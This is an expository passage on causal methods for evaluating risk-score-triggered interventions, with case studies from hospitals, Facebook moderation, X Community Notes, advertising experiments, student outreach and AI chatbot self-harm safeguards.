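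The method assumes that treating one patient doesn't affect another's outcome, which may be wrong if a rapid-response nurse can attend only one of them. It also assumes that the patient population and the treatment's effect stay the same over time. It allows for only one decision per patient, so it doesn't solve Stanford's problem of repeated scores. The researchers recommend waiting before the first update, then making small and infrequent changes, so that the system doesn't react to random variation.

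### Retraining on outcomes that treatment has changed

Developers usually train the first version of a risk model on patients treated without it, so its score estimates risk under ordinary care. Once the score triggers treatment, new records reflect the effects of that treatment. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model that assigns a higher risk of emergency admission to patients on a certain drug. Doctors see the high scores and take patients off the drug. A new model trained on the original prescriptions and later admissions will then underestimate the drug's danger.

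Repeated retraining can make the score swing back and forth. Suppose some patients have a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and scores above 30% trigger treatment. The first model scores them at 50%, so they all get treatment and 10% have the outcome. The retrained model scores them at 10%, so nobody treats them and half have the outcome. The next model scores them at 50% again. Liley and colleagues prove that, when staff respond more strongly to higher scores, predictions can either oscillate like this or settle at a value that includes the effect of the response.

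It isn't necessarily better for the score to settle. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the score for patients like these settles at 30%. Their untreated risk is 50%, so they get milder treatment than they need, and 30% of them go on to have the outcome.

This also undermines matching on the risk score. Suppose a group of patients has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and staff treated half of them. Then 30% of the group had the outcome, and the retrained model scores them at 30%. Other patients, whom nobody treated, have a true risk of 30% and get the same score. If the analyst matches on the score alone and pairs treated patients from the first group with untreated patients from the second, treatment appears to reduce risk by 20 percentage points when it actually reduces it by 40. Regression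 discontinuity can still be valid with a retrained score if the score is computed before treatment, but the patients near the threshold may have a very different untreated risk from those who were near it before retraining.

An effective response can also make a good model look inaccurate, which may prompt its owner to retrain it. In simulations by Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a model's real accuracy stayed constant while the probability of intervention rose by 0.16. The share of alerts that appeared correct fell about 65% below its true value. They correct this share with the formula

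share of alerted patients who have the outcome − (effect of the system on all patients' risk / share of patients with an alert).

For example, if 10% of patients trigger an alert, 12% of those deteriorate, and the system has lowered the risk across all patients by 0.8 percentage points, the corrected share is 12% + 0.8% / 10% = 20%. But the formula needs a good estimate of the system's effect, which is what an evaluation is meant to measure. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the effect of the treatment itself, assuming no unmeasured confounding.

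Retraining only on untreated patients doesn't solve the problem when staff choose whom to treat. A doctor may have examined an untreated, high-scoring patient and judged them safe, so the new model would underestimate the risk for high-scoring patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues instead propose training the next model only on a holdout set, a random sample of patients for whom the hospital calculates no score and provides its usual care.

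Patients in the holdout set lose whatever benefit the score provides. Ansari and colleagues consider this ethically difficult once the score has become part of standard care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives give everyone a less accurate score, whereas a holdout set limits the harm to a small group. Under their assumptions, the total harm grows with the two-thirds power of the population, so a population eight times as large has four times the harm. Because patients are assigned to the holdout set at random, comparing their outcomes with everyone else's would also give a randomised estimate of the combined effect of the score and the response to it.

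## Facebook's automated comment filter

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used regression discontinuity to estimate how the actions of Facebook's comment filter change what people post afterwards. Cheng worked at Meta, which owns Facebook. The filter scores each comment once and acts within moments, so its action can't affect the score that triggered it, whereas an alert at Stanford could change the score that put a patient near the threshold. The study also had more cases near the threshold than Stanford's evaluators, who had only 963 patients there.

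The classifier in the study helps enforce Facebook's policy on violence and incitement. It gives each comment a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score passes the hiding threshold, readers see the comment only if they choose to view all comments. If it passes the higher deletion threshold, Facebook removes the comment and warns its author, and other users see no sign that it existed. An author with one other recent violation also can't post for a day. The study does not report the threshold values.

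The data cover 412 million public comments that 1.3 million adult US users posted in English between 1 June and 31 August 2022. In each thread, the researchers found the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold and tracked the comments after it. They also found each user's first such comment and followed the user for 7, 14, 21 or 28 days. In both cases, they counted later comments (for users, comments and posts) and later violations, meaning comments that Facebook hid or deleted.

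The thresholds don't fully determine which comments Facebook acts on, because users can report low-scoring comments and other systems can exempt high-scoring ones. The researchers therefore used a fuzzy regression discontinuity design.

### Deletion reduced violations, but hiding did not

| Outcome | Effect of deletion (95% interval) | Effect of hiding (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Threads with up to 20 earlier comments: later comments | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) | 0.7 (−1.9 to 3.4) |
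| The same threads: later violations | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) | 0.02 (−0.10 to 0.14) |
| Longer threads: later comments | 43 (−83 to 169) | −9 (−67 to 50) |
| Longer threads: later violations | 2.3 (−3.0 to 7.6) | 0.3 (−0.5 to 1.1) |
| First-time offenders: comments in 7 days | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −0.6 (−1.4 to 0.3) |
| First-time offenders: violations in 7 days | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) | 0.007 (−0.011 to 0.026) |
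| First-time offenders: comments in 28 days | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) | −0.4 (−6.1 to 5.4) |
| First-time offenders: violations in 28 days | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) | 0.032 (−0.007 to 0.071) |
| Repeat offenders: comments in 7 days | −3.4 (−8.4 to 1.6) | 0.9 (−1.1 to 3.0) |
| Repeat offenders: violations in 7 days | −0.107 (−0.187 to −0.027) | −0.002 (−0.034 to 0.029) |

Deletion has large effects. Short threads just below the deletion threshold later received an average of 27.7 comments and 1.5 violations. First-time offenders just below it averaged 13 posts and 0.23 violations in the next week. Deletion cut violations in this group by about half.

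Much of that reduction could come from first-time offenders posting less. They posted about 35% less in the week after a deletion. If they had kept breaking the rules at the same rate per comment, violations would have fallen by 0.08, about two-thirds of the estimated 0.117. This split is rough because the estimates apply to comments whose treatment depended on the threshold, while the averages cover all comments just below it.

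Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that commenters soon return to their usual level of posting but continue to break fewer rules. The evidence for the return is weak. The 28-day estimate for comments is smaller than the 7-day one, but its interval includes both zero and the 7-day estimate, and it covers 60,175 commenters, compared with 162,149 at 7 days. The reduction in violations is clearer, though the 7-day estimate is already more than half of the 28-day total.

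None of the estimates for hiding was statistically significant. For first-time offenders, the confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than 0.011 violations in the first week, and that bound is less than a tenth of the estimated effect of deletion. Hiding may still protect readers, since fewer of them see the comment.

A comment just below the deletion threshold is normally hidden, so the deletion estimates compare deletion plus a warning with hiding. They don't show how much of the effect comes from the warning. After a deletion in a short thread, other people in the thread posted 7.4 fewer comments and committed 0.88 fewer violations. Most readers wouldn't have seen a hidden comment either, which complicates the researchers' suggestion that deletion stops rule-breaking from spreading. Perhaps the warned commenter returned to the thread less often, which left others with fewer comments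 to argue with. The count excludes the commenter's own comments but includes other people's replies to them.

### What the comment log makes possible

The main analyses of short threads used 190,885 threads near the deletion threshold and 868,632 near the hiding threshold. Estimates from samples this large can still be imprecise, because a few threads attract very many comments. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 190 comments for short threads and 1,700 for longer ones, so the null result for deletion in longer threads is only weak evidence that deletion has no effect there.

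The log has a score for every comment, including those Facebook left alone, so the analysts didn't have to reconstruct virtual alerts. Time zero is the moment of posting. The filter acts almost immediately, so users, unlike patients at Johns Hopkins, don't have to remain active through a waiting period to count as treated. Using the first comment near a threshold also avoids the problem with Stanford's highest scores, because later events can't change which comment came first.

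Commenters don't know their comments' scores, so they can't easily adjust a comment to stay just below a threshold, and the researchers found no bunching of scores there. They also ran placebo analyses on comments and violations from before the chosen comment, and none of the 48 estimates was significant.

### Authors who stop posting

Timing bias can return when the outcome is an author's later behaviour. Someone who leaves Facebook in anger after a deletion commits no further violations there, just like someone who reforms. The total number of violations is still a valid outcome, but it doesn't distinguish leaving from reforming. Restricting the analysis to authors who keep posting would be worse, because eligibility would then depend on what they did after time zero.

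Suppose 50 authors break the rules in 1% of their comments and another 50 in 5%, and everyone posts equally often. The average violation rate is 3%. If deletion makes half of the worse group leave and changes nobody else's behaviour, the average among the remaining 75 authors is 2.3%. An analyst who looked only at active authors would wrongly conclude that deletion had improved their behaviour.

Suspensions may also bias the estimate for repeat offenders. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues left the day of suspension out of these offenders' follow-up, since a person who can't post can't break the rules. They don't say whether they left out the same day for authors just below the threshold. If they didn't, follow-up started later for one group than for the other. Suppose authors in heated arguments average 0.10 violations on the first day and 0.02 on each later day, and deletion has no effect. They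 would average 0.22 violations in the seven days from the comment, but 0.14 in the seven days from the end of the suspension. Deletion would appear to prevent 0.08 violations, most of the 0.107 reported for repeat offenders. Leaving out the first day for everyone would remove this bias.

Authors whose comments score just below the threshold can also have a later comment deleted. Like other not-yet-treated controls, they keep the comparison fair, but the estimate may understate the effect of deletion relative to a platform that never deletes anything.

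### Threads that influence each other

The analysis treats each thread as separate, but the same people comment in many threads. Suppose two threads would each get 30 more comments if Facebook deleted nothing. A deletion in thread A prevents 10 comments there, but people post four of those in thread B instead. A then gets 20 comments and B gets 34, so comparing them gives an estimated reduction of 14. The deletion actually reduced comments in A by 10 and comments across both threads by six. If the deletion instead led the warned author to behave better everywhere, B would also become calmer and the comparison would understate the effect.

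Randomising individual users doesn't solve this either. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials of 100,000 members each on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In the later trial, which began in November 2023, the platform hid from half the members any post or comment with a toxicity score of 0.70 or above. This cut their views of offensive posts by 95%, but had no detectable effect on how often they visited or posted, or on how much offensive content they created.

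Members in the other half still saw the offensive posts and could reply to them, and their behaviour could affect neighbours in the filtered half. Nextdoor members interact only with people who live nearby, so randomising whole areas could have kept most of these effects within one group.

Grüning and Katsaros say their result extends Facebook's null result for hiding, and argue that the 95% reduction rules out a weak intervention as the explanation. But only about one in 1,700 posts and one in 400 comments that unfiltered members viewed were offensive, so removing nearly all of them changes little about what a typical member sees. The trials also randomised readers rather than authors, so an author whose post the filter hid still had an audience in the control group. They therefore test the effect of seeing fewer offensive posts and comments, whereas Facebook's author-level estimates concern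 people whose own comments the platform hid.

Like the Stanford estimates, the Facebook estimates apply only near a threshold, and a warning may have a different effect on someone who posts an explicit threat. The outcome also depends on what the filter detects, so someone who learns to phrase threats in ways it misses is counted as having stopped.

### The delay before a Community Note

X's Community Notes has a trigger threshold but acts much more slowly. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to a post, and others rate them. A note appears publicly once its helpfulness score reaches 0.4, which requires support from raters who have tended to disagree in the past.

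Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, estimate that a public note reduces later reposts by 61.2% on average. An earlier version, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), describes how they handled the delay before a note appears. They matched each post that got a public note to a similar post whose proposed note never became public. They then gave the control post a virtual display time at the same age, so if a note appeared 10 hours after one post, follow-up for the other also started at 10 hours.

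Reposts fall quickly as a post ages. If a post gets 500 reposts in the six hours before a note and 250 in the six hours after, the note may have had no effect. The researchers therefore used a difference-in-differences design, comparing reposts 1 to 12 hours after the display time with those 2 to 4 hours before it.

In the 2024 analysis, notes reduced reposts by 39% in the first hour and 68% in the twelfth. But the median note took 18.1 hours to appear, and posts with public notes typically got half of the reposts from their first 36 hours within about 6 hours. If the rate of reposting halved every 6.25 hours, 13% of a post's reposts would still be to come when a note appeared at 18.1 hours. Preventing 61.2% of those would reduce the post's total by only about 8%.

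The controls are never-treated, meaning their notes never became public. A post that keeps spreading probably attracts more raters, so its note is more likely to become public. Excluding posts whose notes later became public would therefore leave controls that stopped spreading sooner, making notes look less effective. This bias is probably modest because only 10.1% of all proposed notes became public, though the share may be higher for widely shared posts.

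Another option is a regression discontinuity at the threshold of 0.4. According to University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*, researchers who applied this to 264,600 posts found that authors were 32% more likely to delete a post when the note was public. JLU Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media* reports an increase of 94.3% in the matched study. The estimates could differ because a note that barely reaches 0.4 may be less convincing than most public notes.

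The score also has to come from before the note became public. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that about 3% of notes with final scores around 0.2 had been public at some point, and that the share reaches 100% only at scores around 0.6. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), notes received more ratings after they became public, and the balance of ratings became more favourable. A note's final score therefore partly reflects the treatment, as do the highest scores at Stanford.

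### Do corrected authors change?

*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) used the same virtual display times to study 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note. After a first public note, users' posting changed by −0.1% (95% interval −2.7% to 2.6%) relative to controls. The number of misleading posts didn't clearly change either. The data exclude accounts suspended, deleted or made private before collection, so the study can't show whether notes drive users away.

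The quarter of accounts with the most misleading earlier posts seemed to post 10.2% more after a note. This estimate may be too high because the researchers kept corrected accounts that got another note during the four weeks, but dropped controls that got one. Accounts that post more have more chances to get a note, so this rule tends to remove controls whose posting increased.

Suppose notes have no effect, and 100 corrected authors and 100 controls each start at 100 posts a week. In each group, 20 accounts then double their output, which raises the group's average to 120. If half of those 20 controls get a note and the analyst drops them, the remaining 90 controls average 111, and corrected authors appear to post 8% more than controls. Chuai and colleagues also ran the main analysis without corrected authors who got further notes, and again found no overall change. They did not report that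 check for the most misleading quarter of authors, who are probably the most likely to get another note.

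## Observational estimates set against randomised trials

The evaluators of Community Notes and of Massey's student support had no randomised trial of the same intervention to check their matched estimates against. Researchers can still test the methods by using observational data to estimate an effect that a trial has already measured. Two such benchmark studies, one of a hospital treatment and one of online advertising, had very different results.

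### Albumin for patients with sepsis

Patients with sepsis often need fluid through a drip to restore their blood volume. The usual fluids, crystalloids, are cheap and safe, but much of the fluid leaks out of the blood vessels. Adding albumin, a blood protein, should keep more of it in the vessels. Pooled trials showed no clear effect of albumin on deaths within 28 days, with an odds ratio of 0.93 (95% interval 0.80 to 1.08).

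Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2023), in *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, tried to reproduce that result from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive care stays at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. They began by specifying a target trial, the randomised trial that would answer the question:

- **Patients:** adults in intensive care with sepsis and at least 24 hours of follow-up
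- **Treatment:** albumin and crystalloids during the first 24 hours
- **Comparison:** crystalloids only during the first 24 hours
- **Time zero:** the first dose of crystalloids
- **Outcome:** death within 28 days

The records contained 18,421 such patients, of whom 3,559 received albumin. Doctors clearly had not chosen the albumin patients at random. About 80% of them needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, compared with 42% of the others, but only 31% were emergency admissions, compared with 57%.

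The researchers adjusted for 24 confounders, including age, severity scores, laboratory results and antibiotics. They tried propensity score matching, propensity weighting, outcome models and two kinds of doubly robust estimator. Each method needs a model of treatment, of the outcome or of both, and they fitted linear and random forest versions of these models. A random forest averages many decision trees and can pick up thresholds and interactions that a linear model misses. They then varied one choice at a time.

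| Choice | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for starting albumin | 24 hours | No clear effect |
| | 72 hours | Albumin looks markedly better |
| Confounders | All 24 | No clear effect |
| | All except antibiotics | Almost the same |
| | All except clinical measurements | Sizeable bias |
| | Only age, sex, race, insurance and emergency admission | Close to the unadjusted difference |
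| Estimator | Random forests, with methods other than matching | No clear effect in almost every case |
| | Linear models in a doubly robust estimator | Albumin appears to reduce deaths |
| | Random forest with propensity score matching | Implausibly high estimate |

The 72-hour result is due to immortal time bias, since albumin patients had to survive until their first dose. The 24-hour version largely avoids this because every patient had to have at least 24 hours of follow-up. As in a landmark analysis, the estimate therefore applies only to patients who survived the first day.

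Lengthening the window made albumin look better with every estimator tested, including the doubly robust ones. An analyst who started with 72 hours and compared several methods would have found that they all shifted in the same direction, and might have been reassured. Errors from the choice of estimator are easier to notice because the methods disagree.

The doubly robust estimator with random forests came close to the trial results, and Doutreligne and colleagues judge it the most reliable. The forests seem to have mattered more than the double robustness. With forests, simpler methods such as weighting also found no clear effect, whereas the doubly robust estimator with linear models found a benefit. Both of those linear models may have been wrong. The doubly robust methods did give the narrowest intervals.

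The trial results are also easy to match. If 20% of patients die on crystalloids alone, an odds ratio between 0.80 and 1.08 corresponds to anything from 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 1.3 more. A method that finds a modest benefit is therefore not clearly wrong, and a method that wrongly pulls every estimate towards no effect would seem very accurate. The researchers also knew the trial results when they judged the estimators. Without those results, they would have had several conflicting estimates and less reason to prefer one.

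A method that estimates the average effect correctly can still be wrong for particular patients. When the researchers used a linear model to describe how the effect varied, they estimated that albumin helped patients with septic shock, patients over 60 and, to a lesser extent, men. An earlier trial had also found a benefit in septic shock. When the researchers used a random forest for this last step, albumin appeared to increase deaths in every subgroup, which contradicts their average estimate of about zero.

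### Advertising experiments at Facebook

The albumin study tests the methods on a single treatment. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested them on 663 US Facebook advertising experiments that started between November 2019 and March 2020. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and two other colleagues had published a similar comparison of 15 Facebook experiments in 2019, with fewer variables and no machine learning estimator. Moakler works for Meta, and the other two were part-time Meta employees so that they could use the data.

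Each experiment randomly divided an advertiser's target audience into a test group, which could see the ad, and a control group, which couldn't. When the ad won an auction to be shown to a control user, Facebook showed that user the second-placed ad instead. The median experiment lasted 30 days and included 7.4 million users. Many experiments measured several outcomes, such as viewing a page, adding a product to a basket or buying it, giving 1,673 comparisons in total.

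In the median experiment, 77% of test users saw the ad. The effect on those users is the difference between the test and control groups divided by the share exposed, as in a fuzzy regression discontinuity. Results are reported as lift, the percentage increase over what the same users would have done without the ad.

For the observational estimates, they discarded the control group and compared test users who saw the ad with test users who didn't, which is the comparison available to an advertiser who runs a campaign without an experiment. They had more than 5,000 variables per user, covering personal details, interests, recent activity and earlier purchases from the advertiser. They also had Facebook's prediction of how likely the user was to respond to the ad, which has much the same role in this system as the risk score has at Massey.

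The simpler of their two methods sorted users into 100 bands by propensity score, compared exposed and unexposed users within each band, and averaged the differences, weighting each band by its number of exposed users. The other was double machine learning, a doubly robust estimator that uses machine learning for both of its models. To stop the models from fitting noise, the researchers trained them on two-thirds of the users, applied them to the remaining third, and then rotated the thirds, which required more than 10,000 deep learning models.

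| Type of outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Propensity score bands | Double machine learning | Median error of double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% | 115 points |
| Middle, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% | 103 points |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% | 57 points |

The estimates from double machine learning were statistically indistinguishable from the experimental results in 415 of the 1,673 comparisons (25%), compared with 11% for the propensity score bands. Even these shares may overstate the methods' accuracy, because a very imprecise estimate can be far from the experimental result and still not differ significantly from it.

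Both adjustment methods were more accurate than the raw comparison about four times in five, but double machine learning removed at least 80% of the bias in only 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the type of outcome. It could also badly underestimate lift. Among middle outcomes with a true lift of around 56%, a quarter of its estimates were below −100%, which is impossible because it implies that a negative number of users would have responded without the ad.

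Small effects are part of the difficulty. Suppose 1.05% of users who see an ad buy the product and 1.00% would have bought it anyway, a lift of 5%. If the analyst estimates that 0.85% would have bought it anyway, the estimated lift is 24%. That error of 0.15 percentage points is three times the true effect, though it would hardly matter in a study of sepsis deaths.

A biased estimate can still lead to the right decision. An advertiser who needs a 30% lift to break even would correctly drop a campaign with an estimated lift of 24% and a true lift of 5%, but would wrongly keep one with an estimated lift of 58% and a true lift of 18%.

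### Why 5,000 variables were not enough

Gordon and colleagues think the data were a bigger problem than the models. A user sees an ad only if the ad enters an auction and wins, and the user scrolls far enough. The auction's outcome depends on rival bids at that moment and on the system's latest prediction about the user. Facebook didn't keep these details for every auction. The researchers had most user characteristics from the Sunday before the campaign and the prediction from the first auction involving the user, but the delivery system kept updating its predictions throughout the campaign.

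Facebook's equivalent of the risk score was out of date for many of the exposures it was meant to explain. At Massey, the score at least comes from the month before the contact. Matching on an old score leaves out whatever has happened since, which for an advertising campaign includes how much time the user is spending online.

Gordon and colleagues argue that chance creates overlap even when an algorithm picks the ads. One of their examples is a user who misses the campaign while hiking with little internet access. That user may look identical in the log to one who saw the ad, but isn't a good control, because without internet access they can't buy anything online either.

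Suppose an ad has no effect on 100,000 users who look identical before the campaign. Half of them happen to spend the month online, and 2% of these buy the product. The rest are mostly offline, and 0.5% of them buy it. The ad reaches 95% of the online half and 60% of the offline half.

| | Online half | Offline half | Total users | Purchases | Purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the ad | 47,500 | 30,000 | 77,500 | 1,100 | 1.42% |
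| Did not see it | 2,500 | 20,000 | 22,500 | 150 | 0.67% |

The useless ad appears to increase purchases by 113%. No model can correct this using data from before the campaign, because the two halves were the same then. The unexposed users are also never-treated controls, meaning that they went the whole campaign without seeing the ad, and users who stayed offline were more likely to do so.

Better logs might solve the problem. Gordon and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who built a system for bidding on ads and recorded the details of each bid. An observational estimate from those data matched the result of a randomised experiment. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points, so storing all the data would be expensive. A university that contacts about a thousand students a year could record why staff chose each one at very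 little cost.

The errors were smaller in campaigns aimed at new customers than in those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, perhaps because the second group contains more people who were about to buy anyway. They were also smaller when few users would have responded without the ad, when there were more users, and when the ad reached a smaller share of them. But they remained large even in these cases.

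The share of users exposed matters because the unexposed users have to stand in for all the exposed ones. For the effect on the treated, each unexposed user's prediction error has a weight of e/(1 − e), where e is the propensity score. At a score of 0.95 the weight is 19, so a few unusual users can dominate the result.

### Randomised trials of student outreach

No trial has tested Massey's programme, but several randomised trials have tested similar outreach. The closest is from the Open University, a British distance-learning university. *How Can Predictive Learning Analytics and Motivational Interventions Increase Student Retention* (Herodotou, Naydenova and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of 630 undergraduates whom a model had rated unlikely to complete their studies. Support teams contacted 318 students, chosen at random, by text, phone and email, and the other 312 were controls. The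 contacted group had significantly better retention.

According to Susnjak and colleagues, the model had predicted a 31% to 40% chance of completing for these students. If about 35% of the controls completed, the difference between groups this size would have to be more than 7 percentage points to be statistically significant in a simple comparison. That would be a large effect for a few messages and calls. Small trials that reach significance also tend to overstate the effect, because smaller estimates wouldn't have passed the test.

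*Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (2022) reports a field experiment at a large Dutch university, where counsellors received risk information about individual first-year students. The system accurately predicted which students were at risk, but counselling informed by its predictions neither reduced dropout nor improved academic performance. The trial mainly tests whether the risk information made counselling more effective, so it doesn't show that counselling itself is ineffective.

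Berens, Henao and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on Students*, tested warning emails that a German university sent to students whom a model had classified as likely to drop out. The average effect was not significant. Students who had been active before the warning, particularly outside science and technology subjects, registered for up to two fewer exams and got slightly better grades. Inactive students didn't respond, and dropout rose slightly in programmes with a fixed structure.

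These differences between groups are tentative. The trial's registry entry, Berens et al. (2025), in *FragSte*, gives a planned sample of 1,600 but dates from almost six years after the trial ended in June 2019, so readers can't check which subgroups the researchers had planned to examine. The drop in exam registrations still raises a concern about Massey's main outcome, because a student who takes fewer courses has fewer to fail. Taking fewer courses doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement among Massey's supported students, because they also passed slightly more courses, though that difference was uncertain.

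In two British trials, students who triggered an alert received either an email about support or an email followed by a phone call from an adviser. TASO, a centre that funds research on access to higher education and student outcomes, commissioned the trials at Nottingham Trent University and Sheffield Hallam University. Neither university found that the call made a measurable difference to engagement or to the chance of another alert, although some students said they appreciated the call.

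Both universities had to randomise students before knowing who would trigger an alert, and the evaluators then analysed only those who did. This is sound because the two groups received the same treatment until the first alert, so the assignment couldn't influence who triggered one. The Sheffield Hallam analysis included 514 such students (TASO, *Learner analytics Randomised Controlled Trial (Sheffield Hallam University)*, 2023). The university made its second round of calls part way through week 9, the week when the main outcome was measured, so the trial may have missed some of the benefit.

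In TASO's *Learning analytics Randomised controlled trials (Nottingham Trent University)* (2023), some controls later received the treatment, because students in the email group automatically got a call if they triggered a second alert. Dropping these students would have left only controls who had re-engaged by themselves. The evaluators instead measured engagement over the ten days after each student's first alert, before a second alert was possible. They also kept everyone in the main analysis of later engagement, accepting that it compared an immediate call with a call only if the student remained inactive.

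| University | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open University | Texts, calls and emails against a control group | Better retention |
| Dutch university | Counselling with risk information against a control group | No improvement in dropout or performance |
| German university | Warning email against no warning | No significant average effect |
| Nottingham Trent | Automatic call against an email offering one | No measurable difference |
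| Sheffield Hallam | Email and call against email only | No measurable difference |

None of these trials measured the number of courses failed, so none can confirm or refute Massey's estimate of 0.78 fewer failures. The Open University trial, which is the closest match to Massey in its students and methods of contact, makes some benefit plausible. The size of Massey's estimates is harder to believe. Massey's reported gain of 8.8 points in the cumulative mean grade looks very large compared with the results of a Dutch trial that found no improvement in performance and a German one that found modestly better grades in some students.

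The German result for inactive students is also relevant to Massey's "ghosts", who are still enrolled but have stopped studying. Randomisation puts similar shares of these students in both groups, whether or not the university can identify them. Massey's researchers had to remove them by matching on the risk score. They could test how well this matching works on data from a trial like the German one. They would discard the randomised controls, choose new ones from other students by risk score, and check whether the estimate changes.

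### When observational and randomised results agree

The two benchmark studies differ in too many ways to show exactly why one came closer to its trials than the other. Comparisons within each study are more informative. In the albumin data, lengthening the window from 24 to 72 hours ruined the agreement with the trials, even with all 24 confounders and the best estimator. Time zero therefore has to be aligned before the choice of confounders and estimator can help.

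The log also has to contain the reasons for treatment, which even a large log can lack. Removing the antibiotics from the albumin analysis changed almost nothing, while removing the clinical measurements caused a sizeable bias. Facebook's log had over 200 times as many variables as the albumin study, but lacked the auction details that determined who saw the ad. At Massey, the missing information is why staff contacted one student and not another with the same score.

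Overlap helps only if the reason treatment varies has no other connection to the outcome. Gordon and colleagues suggest using the rules that spread an advertiser's budget over time, which keep an ad out of some auctions at random. A user who misses an ad for that reason is a much better control than one who misses it because they went hiking. Adjusting for more variables can reduce overlap. Doutreligne and colleagues warn against including variables that affect treatment but not the outcome, since they push propensity scores towards 0 or 1 without removing any confounding.

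A comparison group that gets a different treatment rather than none also helps, as it does in drug studies. Every patient in the albumin study was already getting fluid for sepsis, whereas the unexposed group at Facebook included people who had barely used the site.

The problem was more extreme in an old evaluation of job training. As Gordon and colleagues recount, in 1986 LaLonde compared the randomised results of a US programme for disadvantaged workers with estimates that used general survey respondents as controls. Most of those respondents had no use for the training.

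For a risk-score system, a similar comparison group would be units that crossed the trigger threshold and got a different response, such as an email instead of a call. This comparison measures only the difference between the two responses. Every group in the trials at Nottingham Trent and Sheffield Hallam received some contact, so neither university learned whether the email itself helps.

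## Safety monitors in AI chat assistants: designing the evaluation

Companies that run AI chat assistants also use risk scores, mainly to find users who may be thinking about suicide and point them to help. They have published descriptions of these systems and test results for their models' replies. But apparently no one has published an estimate, from logs or a trial, of how the interventions affect users, so an evaluator would have to design the study from scratch.

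### What the companies do and what they have measured

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, runs a classifier (a small AI model) that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it finds them, a banner offers the user a helpline or a chat with a trained professional. According to Anthropic's self-harm protocol, the banner also appears for fiction centred on suicide and for users who want to help someone else, so some people who see it are in no danger themselves. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that users can dismiss the banner and it won't appear again for about two hours.

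In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would start sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. The head of ChatGPT said that the switch is temporary and applies to single messages (quoted in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that also lets adult users name a friend or relative for ChatGPT to alert. When an automated monitor flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send the notification, and OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. Claude's banner involves no human decision, so its effect is harder to evaluate by matching.

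The published results concern the models' replies. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, responded appropriately in 86% of longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for an earlier model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that new safeguards and an updated model cut substandard replies in real conversations about these topics by 65%. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports 39% better performance on test cases where signs of suicide or self-harm were spread over several conversations, after the company began carrying short safety notes from one conversation to the next.

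Transluce, an outside evaluator, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. In its August 2026 results, newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes handled creative writing and roleplay about suicide poorly. A simulated user can't call a helpline or stop using the service, so these tests can't show whether a better reply leads to a better outcome.

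### Two studies of real users

The closest observational estimate concerns a different intervention, refusing a request. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, asked whether users send another message after a refusal. A model's replies are partly random, so it sometimes refuses one prompt and answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used a doubly robust estimator to adjust for the prompt's content and a moderation tool's harm score.

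The study covered 15 models and 19 combinations of model and user group. Thirteen of the combinations gave precise enough estimates. In seven of these, a refusal reduced the probability of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. Adjustment greatly changed the estimates for some models. For Koala-13b, it reduced the raw gap from 21 points to 3, because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue anyway. Kireyev calls the estimates effects on the treated, but the published formula averages over all risky conversations, including those where the model did not refuse.

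The method worked poorly for the strictest model, Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68% of risky prompts. Nearly half of the prompts had an estimated refusal probability above 0.9, which left too few comparable answers.

Randomness in a model's replies could help to evaluate its own suggestion to call a helpline, because it may make the suggestion in one conversation and omit it in another. This randomness is less useful for evaluating a banner triggered by a classifier, which normally gives the same text the same score. If the classifier also reads the model's replies, a chance difference in wording could push the score over the threshold and trigger the banner, but the wording could also affect the user directly.

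*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that flags doubtful or risky chatbot replies. For one week the tool recorded its flags as virtual alerts, hidden from the 45 participants, and in the next week it displayed them. Participants asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of hidden flags and 10.8% of visible ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Everyone saw the flags in the second week, so any other change between the weeks would affect the comparison too.

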